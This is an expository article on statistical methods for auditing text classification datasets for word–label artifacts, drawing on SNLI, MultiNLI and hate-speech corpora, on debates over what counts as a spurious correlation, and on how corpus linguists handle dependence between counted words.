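# Statistical Tests for Word–Label Associations as a Way to Find Bias in Text Classification Datasets

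## Words that give away the label in a dataset

A text classification dataset is a collection of texts, each with a label such as "toxic" or "contradiction". A classifier learns from it to predict the labels of new texts. If a word appears mostly under one label, the classifier can guess that label from the word without doing the task the dataset's makers intended. Statistical tests for word–label associations can find such words. Much of the work on these tests uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 550,000 crowd-written training pairs of English sentences. Its clearest case is the word "nobody", which occurs in 2,381 training pairs. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that 2,368 of those pairs are labelled "contradiction".

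Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one pair from the SNLI dataset, the premise describes a soccer game between men and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport", which is an entailment. The label should depend on both sentences. "Nobody is swimming" conflicts with a caption about a boy doing laps but follows from a caption about a drained pool, so the word "nobody" should not determine the label by itself. Yet in SNLI, 99.5% of the hypotheses containing "nobody" have the same label, because of how people wrote the sentences.

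### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

SNLI's premises are nearly all captions from Flickr30k, an earlier collection of photo descriptions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). A worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. These became the premise's entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. For the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

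Williams, Nangia and Bowman collected a second corpus, MultiNLI, in much the same way (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). It has 433,000 pairs, and its premises come from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls.

Each premise has one hypothesis per label, so the three labels are equally common, and any word in a premise appears about equally often under each label. Serrano and colleagues counted "nobody" in both premises and hypotheses. A premise containing the word would normally add two pairs with other labels for every contradiction, but only 13 pairs containing "nobody" have other labels. Nearly all of the skew must therefore come from the hypotheses.

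A worker who has to write a false caption quickly can do it in a few easy ways. One is to deny the premise outright. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a boy in a large pool and the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". Another is to say that the person in the photo is asleep, since most captions describe activities and a sleeping person can do hardly any of them. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists ten frequent words that strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI. Three are "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps", and another four ("Nobody", "alone", "no", "empty") remove people or things from the scene.

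In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that entailed hypotheses tend to replace specific words with general ones ("animal" for "dog", "outdoors" for "beach") and exact numbers with vaguer ones. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or cause that the caption does not mention. Some of these patterns come from the worked example in the instructions, which contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about catching a stick. The account of what workers were thinking is a conjecture based on the finished sentences, but the match with the instructions is unlikely to be a coincidence. An association like this, which comes from how people made the data and not from the task itself, is called an artifact.

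Checking the labels does not catch artifacts, because the labels can be correct. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers relabel about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of those at least three of the five labels agreed. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. The artifact comes from the mix of examples, since workers hardly ever wrote an entailed or neutral sentence with "nobody" in it.

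### Hypothesis-only models

In 2018 two groups measured how much the hypotheses reveal about their labels by training classifiers on the hypotheses without the premises. With three balanced labels, guessing is right a third of the time, and a hypothesis-only model can beat that only if the hypotheses carry information about their labels. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered set of words and two-word sequences. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. On MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score about 35%, it reached 53.9% for text of the same kinds as the training data and 52.3% for other kinds.

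Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network that reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. They also ran it on eight other NLI datasets. On six of the ten, it beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets in which people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. In five of the others, people only judged existing pairs, and the model did no better than the baseline on three of those.

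Later work with ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained language model, produced similar results. Nguyen (2023), in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, reports 69.4% accuracy on SNLI from hypotheses alone, against 88.3% with both sentences. Román Jaimes reports 61.6% and 89.4%. The two hypothesis-only scores are almost eight points apart despite the shared architecture and corpus, so the score depends on the training as well as the data. It is best read as a minimum for how much of the test set can be guessed from hypotheses alone, since a better-trained model may guess more.

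The leak also inflates the scores of NLI models that read both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that fastText had classified correctly without the premise and pairs that it had not. The best of three such models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This gap of about 20 points is large, though some pairs in the second group may be difficult for unrelated reasons.

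Hypotheses written by language models give away the label more than those written by crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A hypothesis-only classifier built on the language model BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets and 72% on the human-written one. The word "swimming" appears about 16,000 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, and in 92% of cases the label is contradiction. A simple classifier using only ten words scored above 60% on each machine-written set. The problem also appeared with a newer model, GPT-5.2, which Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used in *SEA-NLI* to write an NLI benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures. In their pilot study, frequent words were again tied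 to particular labels, and they banned those words from the final version.

A hypothesis-only score does not identify which words an auditor should ban, because many different regularities can raise it. One is sentence length, since Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral. Another is grammar. On FN+, a dataset built by automatically replacing words with supposed paraphrases, Poliak and colleagues' model beat the baseline although few frequent words were strongly associated with a label. In the samples of correct answers they read, 88% of the "entailed" sentences were grammatical, against 20% of the "not entailed" ones, so the model had apparently learned to detect ungrammatical English. On a third dataset, the model benefited from ordinary world knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is arguably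 not a defect in the data. Both Nguyen and Román Jaimes identify the score's lack of detail as the method's weakness and use statistics on individual words or short phrases to address it.

### One word and one label in a 2×2 table

The basic tool is a four-cell table that sorts every text by whether it contains a given word and whether it has a given label. The counts for "nobody" fill one row, and subtracting them from the training set totals gives the other. Potts (2020), course notes by one of SNLI's makers, lists those totals as 183,416 entailment, 183,187 contradiction and 182,764 neutral pairs. The table excludes another 785 pairs on which the annotators reached no majority.

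| SNLI training pairs | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral | Total | Share contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "nobody" | 2,368 | 13 | 2,381 | 99.5% |
| Without "nobody" | 180,819 | 366,167 | 546,986 | 33.1% |
| All | 183,187 | 366,180 | 549,367 | 33.3% |

If the word and the label were unrelated, about one in three pairs with "nobody" would be contradictions, as among pairs in general, and the first row of the table would show about 794 contradictions instead of 2,368. The assumption that they are unrelated is the null hypothesis, a term unconnected to the "hypothesis" in an NLI pair. The share expected under this assumption is the null proportion, p0. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set p0 at exactly 1/3 when they tested every word in SNLI.

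Some departure from p0 will happen by chance. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A word that occurs in three pairs, all of them contradictions, has a p-value of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 4%. This is weak evidence, since a large vocabulary contains thousands of rare words and many of them will show this pattern by chance. For "nobody", if we treat the pairs as independent draws, the probability of 2,368 or more contradictions in 2,381 pairs has more than a thousand zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though it is easy to misread it that way.

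A weak association can also have a small p-value, because the p-value shrinks as the number of texts grows. The strength of an association is measured by an effect size. The simplest one for a 2×2 table is the difference between the two shares, which for "nobody" is 99.5% minus 33.1%, or about 66 percentage points. Nguyen tested common subjects and verbs of SNLI hypotheses against the overall label shares. When "man" is the subject, 35.1% of the pairs are contradictions, against 33.4% overall, and the p-value, from a test on all three labels at once, is 6 in a billion. The association is almost certainly real, but a classifier that used it to predict contradiction would gain less than two points of accuracy on those sentences. When "sitting" is the main verb, 54.5% of the pairs are contradictions, and the same prediction would gain 21 points.

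### What an audit produces

With three labels, each word needs three such tables. Gardner and colleagues counted 28,000 vocabulary items in SNLI, which makes 84,000 tables, too many to read. An audit summarizes them in a ranked list. Each entry gives a word, the label it goes with, the number of texts the entry is based on, the strength of the association, and the evidence that the association is not due to chance. The 2018 lists ranked words by frequency or by pointwise mutual information (a measure of strength), with no significance test.

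The list describes the data but doesn't show whether a classifier trained on the data relies on the words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) treats these as separate questions. Its software builds a 2×2 table for each candidate pattern and label, tests the association, corrects for the number of tests, requires a minimum strength and repeats the test on held-out data. It then removes the patterns that pass these checks from sentences to see whether a model's predictions change. In the paper's example, "never" is clearly associated with contradiction in MultiNLI, but that doesn't establish whether a BERT model trained on MultiNLI uses the word.

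A full audit takes these steps in order:

1. Decide which associations would be faults. For Gardner and colleagues every single-word association in a language-understanding task is one, but other tasks may call for a narrower rule.
2. Fix what counts as a word and as a text, and allow for texts that are not independent, such as the three hypotheses that one worker wrote for one caption.
3. Choose a significance test, for instance one based on the z-statistic, which expresses the gap between the observed share and p0 in standard errors.
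4. Measure the strength of each association.
5. Correct for the thousands of tests run at once.
6. Allow for the size of the dataset, since in a very large one even trivial associations pass the test.
7. Check whether a trained model uses the flagged words, meaning those whose association passed the chosen threshold.
8. If it does, change the data or the training, then test both the data and the new model again.

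## Deciding which associations are faults

A movie review that contains the word "amazing" is more likely to be positive than negative, and with enough reviews any significance test will detect this. No test on the counts can determine whether the association is a fault in the dataset. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide, and an auditor has to choose among them before interpreting the ranked list of words.

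### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues give the strictest answer. They hold that in a language-understanding task, every association between a single word and a label is spurious, meaning that a model should not be able to benefit from it. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature of the text. For a word x and a task with K labels, this means p(label | x) = 1/K, which is 1/2 for positive and negative reviews and 1/3 for NLI. If some labels are more common than others, the natural condition is that each label is as common among texts with the word as it is overall. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that this change does not affect Gardner and colleagues' argument.

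Their reason is that meaning lies in combinations of words. "Amazing" can follow "not", and it can be sarcastic or part of a metaphor, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, the association between "amazing" and positive reviews reflects how often reviewers use the word in different kinds of sentences. A classifier that exploits it has learned something about reviewers' habits, but not how words combine.

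Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps if the aim is simply to sort reviews accurately, and they object to it only where the dataset should measure understanding. They also allow an exception in their own results. In a second analysis, of whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"), they tested pairs of a verb and a preposition. After "have", a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, but they do not count this as an artifact because English grammar hardly permits anything else. Applying even the strict rule therefore required some knowledge of the language.

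### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein objects that the rule treats very different associations alike. If reviewers like pizza, then both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" are associated with positive labels. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change it. Reviewers could also easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine them using "amazing" as a complaint.

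To make the difference exact, Eisenstein wrote a toy grammar that generates reviews in three parts: a food, a linking verb and an adjective. Only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment. The grammar begins by choosing a food and a sentiment together, with these probabilities:

- pizza and positive: (1 + α)/4
- sushi and negative: (1 + α)/4
- pizza and negative: (1 − α)/4
- sushi and positive: (1 − α)/4

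The number α lies between −1 and 1 and sets how strongly reviewers prefer pizza. If α = 0.4, the four probabilities are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Half of the reviews are about pizza (0.35 + 0.15), so P(positive | pizza) = 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. In general, P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2.

A test on a thousand such reviews would flag "pizza", although changing the food never changes the sentiment. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "counterfactual invariance" for this kind of property. A prediction is counterfactually invariant to an aspect of a text if changing only that aspect never changes the prediction. Eisenstein applies the idea to the correct label, which in the toy grammar is invariant to the food.

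A classifier that predicts "positive" for pizza and "negative" for sushi would be right on 70% of these reviews, but on only 30% of reviews from a town where people prefer sushi (α = −0.4).

The grammar has further rules for the verb and the adjective. With "great" and "disappointing" standing in for all adjectives, a positive review contains "is great" with probability β₊ and "isn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative review contains "is disappointing" with probability β₋ and "isn't great" otherwise. If β₊ = 0.8 and β₋ = 0.2, a thousand reviews divide like this:

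| | "great" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | 400 positive | 100 negative |
| "isn't" | 400 negative | 100 positive |

Of the 800 reviews with "great", exactly half are positive, so the word carries no information about the label and no test would flag it. Yet changing "great" to "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of every one. The adjective's association with the label disappears whenever β₊ = 1 − β₋, because negation then cancels it exactly. However, the verb becomes informative, since 80% of the reviews with "isn't" are negative.

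All three parts of the review are uninformative only if α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 1/2, that is, if people write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is great". With the more natural values β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.8, about 82% of the reviews with "great" are positive and 67% of those with "isn't" are negative. A test on a large sample would flag both words, even though nothing went wrong in collecting the data. A grammar with more rules would add more such conditions, and Eisenstein concludes that real datasets will almost never meet all of them.

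An uneven label share is therefore necessary for a spurious association in the causal sense, but not sufficient. The word "great" can also have an uneven share, and a reader needs it to find the sentiment. A word with an even share can still be relevant to the label, as the table shows.

Gardner and colleagues can reply that "great" is also an unreliable guide, since the rule "great means positive, disappointing means negative" is right for 85% of reviews under the natural values but for 50% under those in the table. The pizza rule is more likely to fail, though. It can fail just because another town has different tastes, whereas the adjective rule would fail this badly only if most unhappy customers wrote "isn't great" and hardly ever "is disappointing". Eisenstein makes the general point that frequencies change between settings more readily than the meanings of words do. For a working classifier,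 that is a good reason to worry about "pizza" before "great".

Neither criterion singles out negation. Many researchers are uneasy when "not" predicts a label but don't mind when "great" does. The toy grammar doesn't support this distinction, since both words can be informative and changing either one changes the label. Eisenstein says that treating negation as a special case requires a further reason, and suggests that across many tasks, we may prefer each word to inform only a few labels directly.

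### Words that matter without settling the label

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, take up negation directly. They ask two questions about a word and a label:

- **Necessity.** Take the texts that have both the word and the label, and replace the word with another that fits the sentence. The probability of necessity is the probability that the correct label changes.
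- **Sufficiency.** Take the texts that have neither the word nor the label, and put the word in. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the text now deserves the label.

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both averages over contexts. A director's name such as "Spielberg" scores low on both in sentiment analysis, so it is irrelevant. The word "not" in NLI scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis does not reliably create one.

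To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace words in 20 randomly sampled examples, then labelled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for words that the hypothesis shares with the premise, and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples, the exact values mean little, but the gap between 0.8 and 0 is too wide to be due to chance. This result counts against Ravuru and Srivastava's view that negation is logically independent of the relation between premise and hypothesis.

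A model should treat the two kinds of word differently. Its prediction should stay the same when another name replaces "Spielberg", but should often change when "not" is removed. Its use of "not" is a fault only if it predicts contradiction from that word alone.

The positions of Gardner and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues are partly compatible, although Joshi and colleagues present them as conflicting. The competency condition concerns how well a word predicts the label on its own, and a dataset can meet it even when every correct answer depends on the word, as in Eisenstein's grammar with β₊ = β₋ = 1/2. The strict versions of the two definitions also agree in outcome. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they admit that some context can override almost any word, which makes nearly all words somewhat spurious. In practice,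 they suggest treating a word as legitimate if its sufficiency is high.

In NLI, a word can matter to the task and still have a faulty association with a label. Changing "sleeping" to "running" in a hypothesis will often change the correct label, so "sleeping" is necessary in this sense too, but it is still an artifact in SNLI because of how workers wrote false captions. Joshi and colleagues make the same observation about negation words, whose association with contradiction comes partly from their meaning and partly from the workers' habit of negating the premise.

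### Competing definitions of "spurious"

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, compare three definitions of a spurious correlation that are common in language research.

One definition calls a correlation spurious if there is no real reason for it, like the one between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI. This matches most people's intuition, but it doesn't settle what counts as a real reason, which is disputed for words like "not". Correlations with a real reason can also mislead. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the writer was pleased. The model rated it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for tracing its predictions all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words.

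Under another definition, a correlation is spurious if it doesn't hold in new contexts. This avoids arguing about reasons, but someone still has to decide how strong a correlation must be, and how much harm it must do elsewhere, to count as spurious.

The third is Gardner and colleagues' rule that every single-word correlation is spurious. It requires the least judgement, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue, as part of a wider case against balancing datasets, that it stops at an arbitrary point. Their example is a training set of four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each word appears once under each label, so the set passes the single-word test. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". If a word's correlation is spurious because context can reverse it, the same is true of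 two-word phrases and longer ones. An audit that finds no single-word correlations has therefore still not checked phrases.

The disagreement extends well beyond language research. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious. Very few papers used a formal causal definition. Most gave one of four reasons: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalize, a human would not use it, or it is harmful.

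The same word can count as a fault on one of these grounds but not on another. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) ranked word pieces by their association with hate speech on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, averaging the scores over the four platforms. "White", "black", "jews", "jew" and "women" were all in the top ten. These associations carry over from one platform to the next, so there is little reason to reject them on the generalization ground. Ramponi and Tonelli still classed them as spurious, because mentioning a group is not in itself hateful and a classifier that reacts to the mention will remove harmless posts about minorities. Schwartz and Stanovsky make a similar exception for social stereotypes, although they generally want models to keep default associations, such as that people are happy to receive gifts.

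Whether an association is a fault also depends on the label. Veitch and colleagues describe a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will receive. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not affect that model's prediction, but it should reverse the prediction of a sentiment model. Even for one label, the answer can depend on how the model is used. In their example, a film's genre may or may not be a reasonable clue to the reviewer's rating. They leave that decision to the analyst, and Eisenstein likewise finds no usable definition of "spurious" without knowledge of the task.

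### Writing down the legitimate words first

Deciding which associations are faults takes judgement, and the best safeguard is to decide before seeing the results, because almost any word in a ranking can look reasonable or suspicious afterwards. For each label, the auditor writes down which words the task itself should make predictive, with a reason for each group of words. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) lists tokens from three datasets that human annotators confirmed as spurious. "Canada" in a dataset of toxic comments is an obvious fault. But the lists also include "not" and "problem" for movie reviews and "average" for Amazon reviews, which many people would have accepted as legitimate signs of sentiment if asked beforehand.

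*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) is a partial precedent for deciding which associations are faults before searching for them. It excluded the words of an existing hate-speech lexicon from its search because they indicate toxicity itself. The most influential remaining tokens included "@", "white", "!" and "you".

The written list should begin with the dataset's purpose. If the dataset tests language understanding, Gardner and colleagues' rule applies and the list of legitimate words is empty. If the goal is a working classifier, Joshi and colleagues' two questions help the auditor decide which words to list. A word belongs on the list if adding it to a text would usually make the label correct. If the label depends on the word only in combination with others, the auditor should note that, because a model should use the word rather than ignore it.

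A second list should name words that must not predict the label, however weak their association with it. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports how three groups of words correlate with the toxic label in 86,000 tweets. The correlation was 0.67 for swear words, 0.26 for slurs and other possibly offensive names for minorities, and 0.04 for neutral identity words such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim". Strength is a poor guide to which associations are faults, because the weakest of these three is the most clearly a fault. The last two groups each appear in about 4% of the training tweets, so rarity does not explain the gap between their correlations.

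Ravuru and Srivastava found the same problem with CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none named a demographic group. An auditor who read only the top of such a ranking would see legitimate words and might conclude that the data were fine.

Two people should draw up the lists separately and record where they differ. Ramponi and Tonelli had two annotators classify the 200 highest-ranked word pieces, with five example posts for each piece. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussion. Some of the remaining disagreements were about what the terms meant. These annotators worked from a finished ranking, but the method works just as well for lists written in advance.

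Nobody can foresee every word. A flagged word on neither list should count as a suspected fault until someone gives a reason to accept it, and the auditor should mark any such later addition as made after seeing the results. For the three tasks discussed here, the lists might start like this:

| Task | Should predict the label | Should not predict it | Needs a decision in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
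| NLI, hypothesis words | None | All words, including "nobody", "sleeping" and "not" | General words such as "outdoors" |
| Sentiment of reviews | Words of praise and complaint, such as "great" and "awful" | Names of actors, directors, foods and places | Genre words; "not" |
| Toxicity of posts | Insults, slurs used as attacks, threats | Neutral identity words, topics such as "football", platform marks such as "RT" | Friendly swearing, reclaimed slurs |

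In NLI, no word should predict the label by itself, because the label should depend on both sentences. General words are the hardest case. "Someone is outdoors" is true of more photos than "someone is surfing", so some link between "outdoors" and entailment would probably remain in any fair sample of pairs. An auditor who follows Gardner and colleagues will still call this link a fault. Words like "not" shouldn't predict the label on their own either, but a sound model has to read them together with the premise.

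In sentiment analysis, words of praise and complaint are the evidence for the label. Ravuru and Srivastava's software flagged ten groups of words in each of two review datasets, and nearly all the groups were of this kind. They regard these associations as what the task measures, and their tests found no sign that a BERT model misused them. An auditor who wants a test of understanding would make no exception for these words and would treat "great" like any other word. Associations with names are easier to classify as faults because a film's quality does not follow from its cast, though reviewers may well prefer some actors.

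Zhou and colleagues point out that NLI artifacts mostly arise while people create the data, whereas identity words occur in toxic posts because of how people treat minorities. Even a perfectly representative sample would therefore contain the association, so the reason to call it a fault is the harm to the people whose posts a classifier removes. Swear words are a borderline case, because people also use them among friends or for emphasis. A standard model that Zhou and colleagues trained on these tweets wrongly flagged about 65% of the non-toxic tweets that contained swear words, compared with 10% of those with neutral identity words. Some of those errors may be mistakes in the labels, which they found to be common, but the rate is high enough to justify continued checks of the words on the legitimate list.

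## Counting words so that the test's assumptions hold

Before running a test, the auditor has to turn the texts into the counts of a 2×2 table. This means deciding what counts as a word, which part of each example to search, and whether to count every occurrence of a word or only the texts that contain it. The standard tests also assume that the counted items are independent. In labelled datasets they often are not, and then too many words usually appear significantly associated with a label.

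### Words, stop words and rare words

Gardner and colleagues and Serrano and colleagues both remove punctuation and split the text at spaces. This turns "there's" into "theres", which is among the 50 words that Serrano and colleagues found most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. They had filtered out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "there"), but the filter evidently did not remove the fused form. In an NLI audit, fused contractions also divide the evidence on negation, because "isnt" and "not" get separate tables. Splitting contractions has side effects too. When Bestgen (2017) compared British and American texts in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests*, the standard tests flagged "t", "m", "d" and "ai", which look like pieces of "ain't" and similar forms. The choice of how to split text matters even more in languages that allow several reasonable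 ways to do it.

Lowercasing is usually right, since the capital in "Nobody" shows only that the word began a sentence. Merging different forms of a word is riskier. In the lists from Serrano and colleagues, "sitting" and "sits" are associated with contradiction, but the nonstandard "sitted" is associated with entailment, so counting them together would partly cancel the two patterns.

Serrano and colleagues dropped stop words because these appear in so many examples that even a slight skew gives them a high z-statistic. Román Jaimes had a similar problem when ranking phrases by LMI, a measure that gives extra weight to frequent phrases. The top phrase for contradiction was "in the", although only 42% of its occurrences have that label. But filtering out stop words can also remove real artifacts. Gardner and colleagues kept them and found that "for" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for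 the neutral label, which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to make a caption uncertain. "No" is one of the ten contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues listed, but it is missing from the filtered top 50, probably because it was on the stop list. It is safer to test every word and, if stop words are hidden at all, to hide them only when displaying the results.

Very rare words can be dropped without losing any significant results, because they cannot pass the test. Gardner and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01 divided by 28,000, or about 1 in 2.8 million. If a word occurs in 13 texts and all of them have the same label, its exact p-value with p0 = 1/3 is (1/3)¹³, or about 1 in 1.6 million. A word must therefore occur in at least 14 texts to pass.

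The minimum should apply to a word's total count across all labels. When Serrano and colleagues reweighted their training data, they used only words that appeared at least 100 times and excluded any that were missing from at least one label. The second rule makes sense for reweighting, because no set of weights can balance a word that has no examples under some label. In an audit, it would exclude words that occur under only one label and therefore fully reveal it. Román Jaimes reports that "nobody is" occurs in SNLI only in contradictions, so an audit of two-word phrases with this rule would miss it.

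### Premise, hypothesis or both

Serrano and colleagues counted words in premises and hypotheses together, which weakens the measured associations in SNLI because premise words are balanced across the labels. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, 60% of them contradictions, and also in 1,000 premises. Those premises belong to 3,000 pairs, a third of them contradictions. If no pair has the word in both sentences, the pooled count is 1,600 contradictions out of 4,000, or 40%. The gap from p0 shrinks from 27 percentage points to 7, and the z-statistic falls from about 18 to 9 even though the sample is four times as large.

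Pooling premises and hypotheses barely changes the rank of "nobody" because captions rarely contain it, but a word that is common in captions can drop far down the ranking. An NLI audit should therefore count words in the hypotheses and premises separately. In SNLI, a clear skew in the premise counts would suggest an error such as missing pairs. In a dataset whose premises do not repeat, a premise word skewed toward one label may itself be an artifact.

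### Occurrences or texts

Gardner and colleagues count each appearance of a word separately, even within one example, whereas Serrano and colleagues record only whether the example contains it. Suppose ten restaurant reviews mention pizza, five positive and five negative. Nine of them use the word once, and one positive review uses it 16 times. If we count reviews, 5 of 10 are positive and z is 0. If we count occurrences, 20 of 25 are in positive reviews and z is 3. A z at least that high would happen by chance about once in 740 tries if the occurrences were independent, but here it results from one review repeating the word.

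Such repetition is normal. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) describes how Kenneth Church split texts in two and found that a word was much more likely to appear in the second part if it had appeared in the first. For a name with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a text, the chance of it appearing twice would be 1 in a million if occurrences were independent. Church estimated that it was closer to 1 in 2,000.

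The tendency also varies from word to word. In *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues compared "for" and "I", which are about equally common in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. They calculated how often each word must occur in a 2,000-word text to be unusually frequent at the 1% level. If occurrences were independent, the threshold would be 29 for both words. Based on how the words actually vary between texts, it was 37 for "for" and 110 for "I", which some texts use very often and others hardly at all.

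Counting each text once removes this problem. This changes little for most content words in SNLI, because a short sentence seldom repeats them, but it matters for reviews, forum comments and longer documents. It also ignores repetition that may be informative, for example if comments with several insults are more often toxic than comments with one. An auditor can test "contains the word at least twice" as a separate feature, again counting each text once.

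### Texts that are not independent

Two texts containing a word are independent if knowing the label of one does not help to predict the label of the other. Texts with the same author or source often aren't independent. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that 380 people wrote the 402,517 examples in MultiNLI, and that one of them wrote 9.6%. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of 84 writers produced 24%. If one such writer often contradicts captions by saying that everyone is sleeping, 300 hypotheses with "sleeping" are evidence of one person's habit, but a standard test treats them as 300 separate pieces of evidence. "Sitted" may be an example of this in SNLI, since probably few workers wrote it.

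Geva and colleagues also measured how recognizable the writers are by training a BERT model to identify each dataset's five most productive writers from their examples. It scored 0.8 out of 1 on the top OpenBookQA writer but below 0.5 on the MultiNLI writers. Adding the writer's identifier to the input of a model trained on the task itself raised accuracy by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA and 1.6 points on MultiNLI. Personal style therefore seems to matter less in MultiNLI than in OpenBookQA, though these tests do not measure how consistently a writer pairs a particular word with one label.

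Instructions influence all the workers at once. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks and found that workers reproduced patterns from the examples in their instructions. Comparing workers can't reveal this influence, because they all read the same instructions. The methods below can show whether an association would probably recur with new workers, but not whether it would recur with new instructions.

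### How many false findings result

Corpus linguists have measured the effect of violating the test's assumptions. They compare the vocabulary of two collections of texts, such as fiction by men and by women. The two collections correspond to two labels in a classification dataset. They usually use the chi-squared test on a 2×2 table of word occurrences. In *Comparing word frequencies across corpora*, Kilgarriff (1996) called the test inappropriate for this purpose and proposed one based on ranks.

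*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from British fiction. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in texts by men and 169 times in texts by women, and the chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.0001. But only 5 of the 409 texts contain the name, and one text accounts for all 408 uses by men. A test that resamples whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78.

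To find out how general the problem is, the researchers took the first 2,000 words of each text and randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two groups. They repeated this 500 times and tested 3,302 words each time. Random groups have no systematic differences, so the p-values of a sound test should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 57.6% of the words, the chi-squared p-values clearly departed from this pattern. This percentage is the share of words for which the test was unreliable, not its false positive rate. Three tests based on whole texts were unreliable for only 3.6% to 4.8% of the words, which were rare or concentrated in a few texts. When the researchers shuffled individual words instead of whole texts, the chi-squared p-values were no longer too small for any word. The clustering of words within texts therefore explains the excess of small p-values.

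Bestgen (2014), in *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, counted false findings by shuffling whole texts 10,000 times among five collections of English texts from different countries. The threshold was so strict that only about ten of the shuffles should have produced any significant word. All 10,000 did, with an average of 170 words each, even though a filter had removed words concentrated in a small part of a collection. Without the filter, the average was 577.

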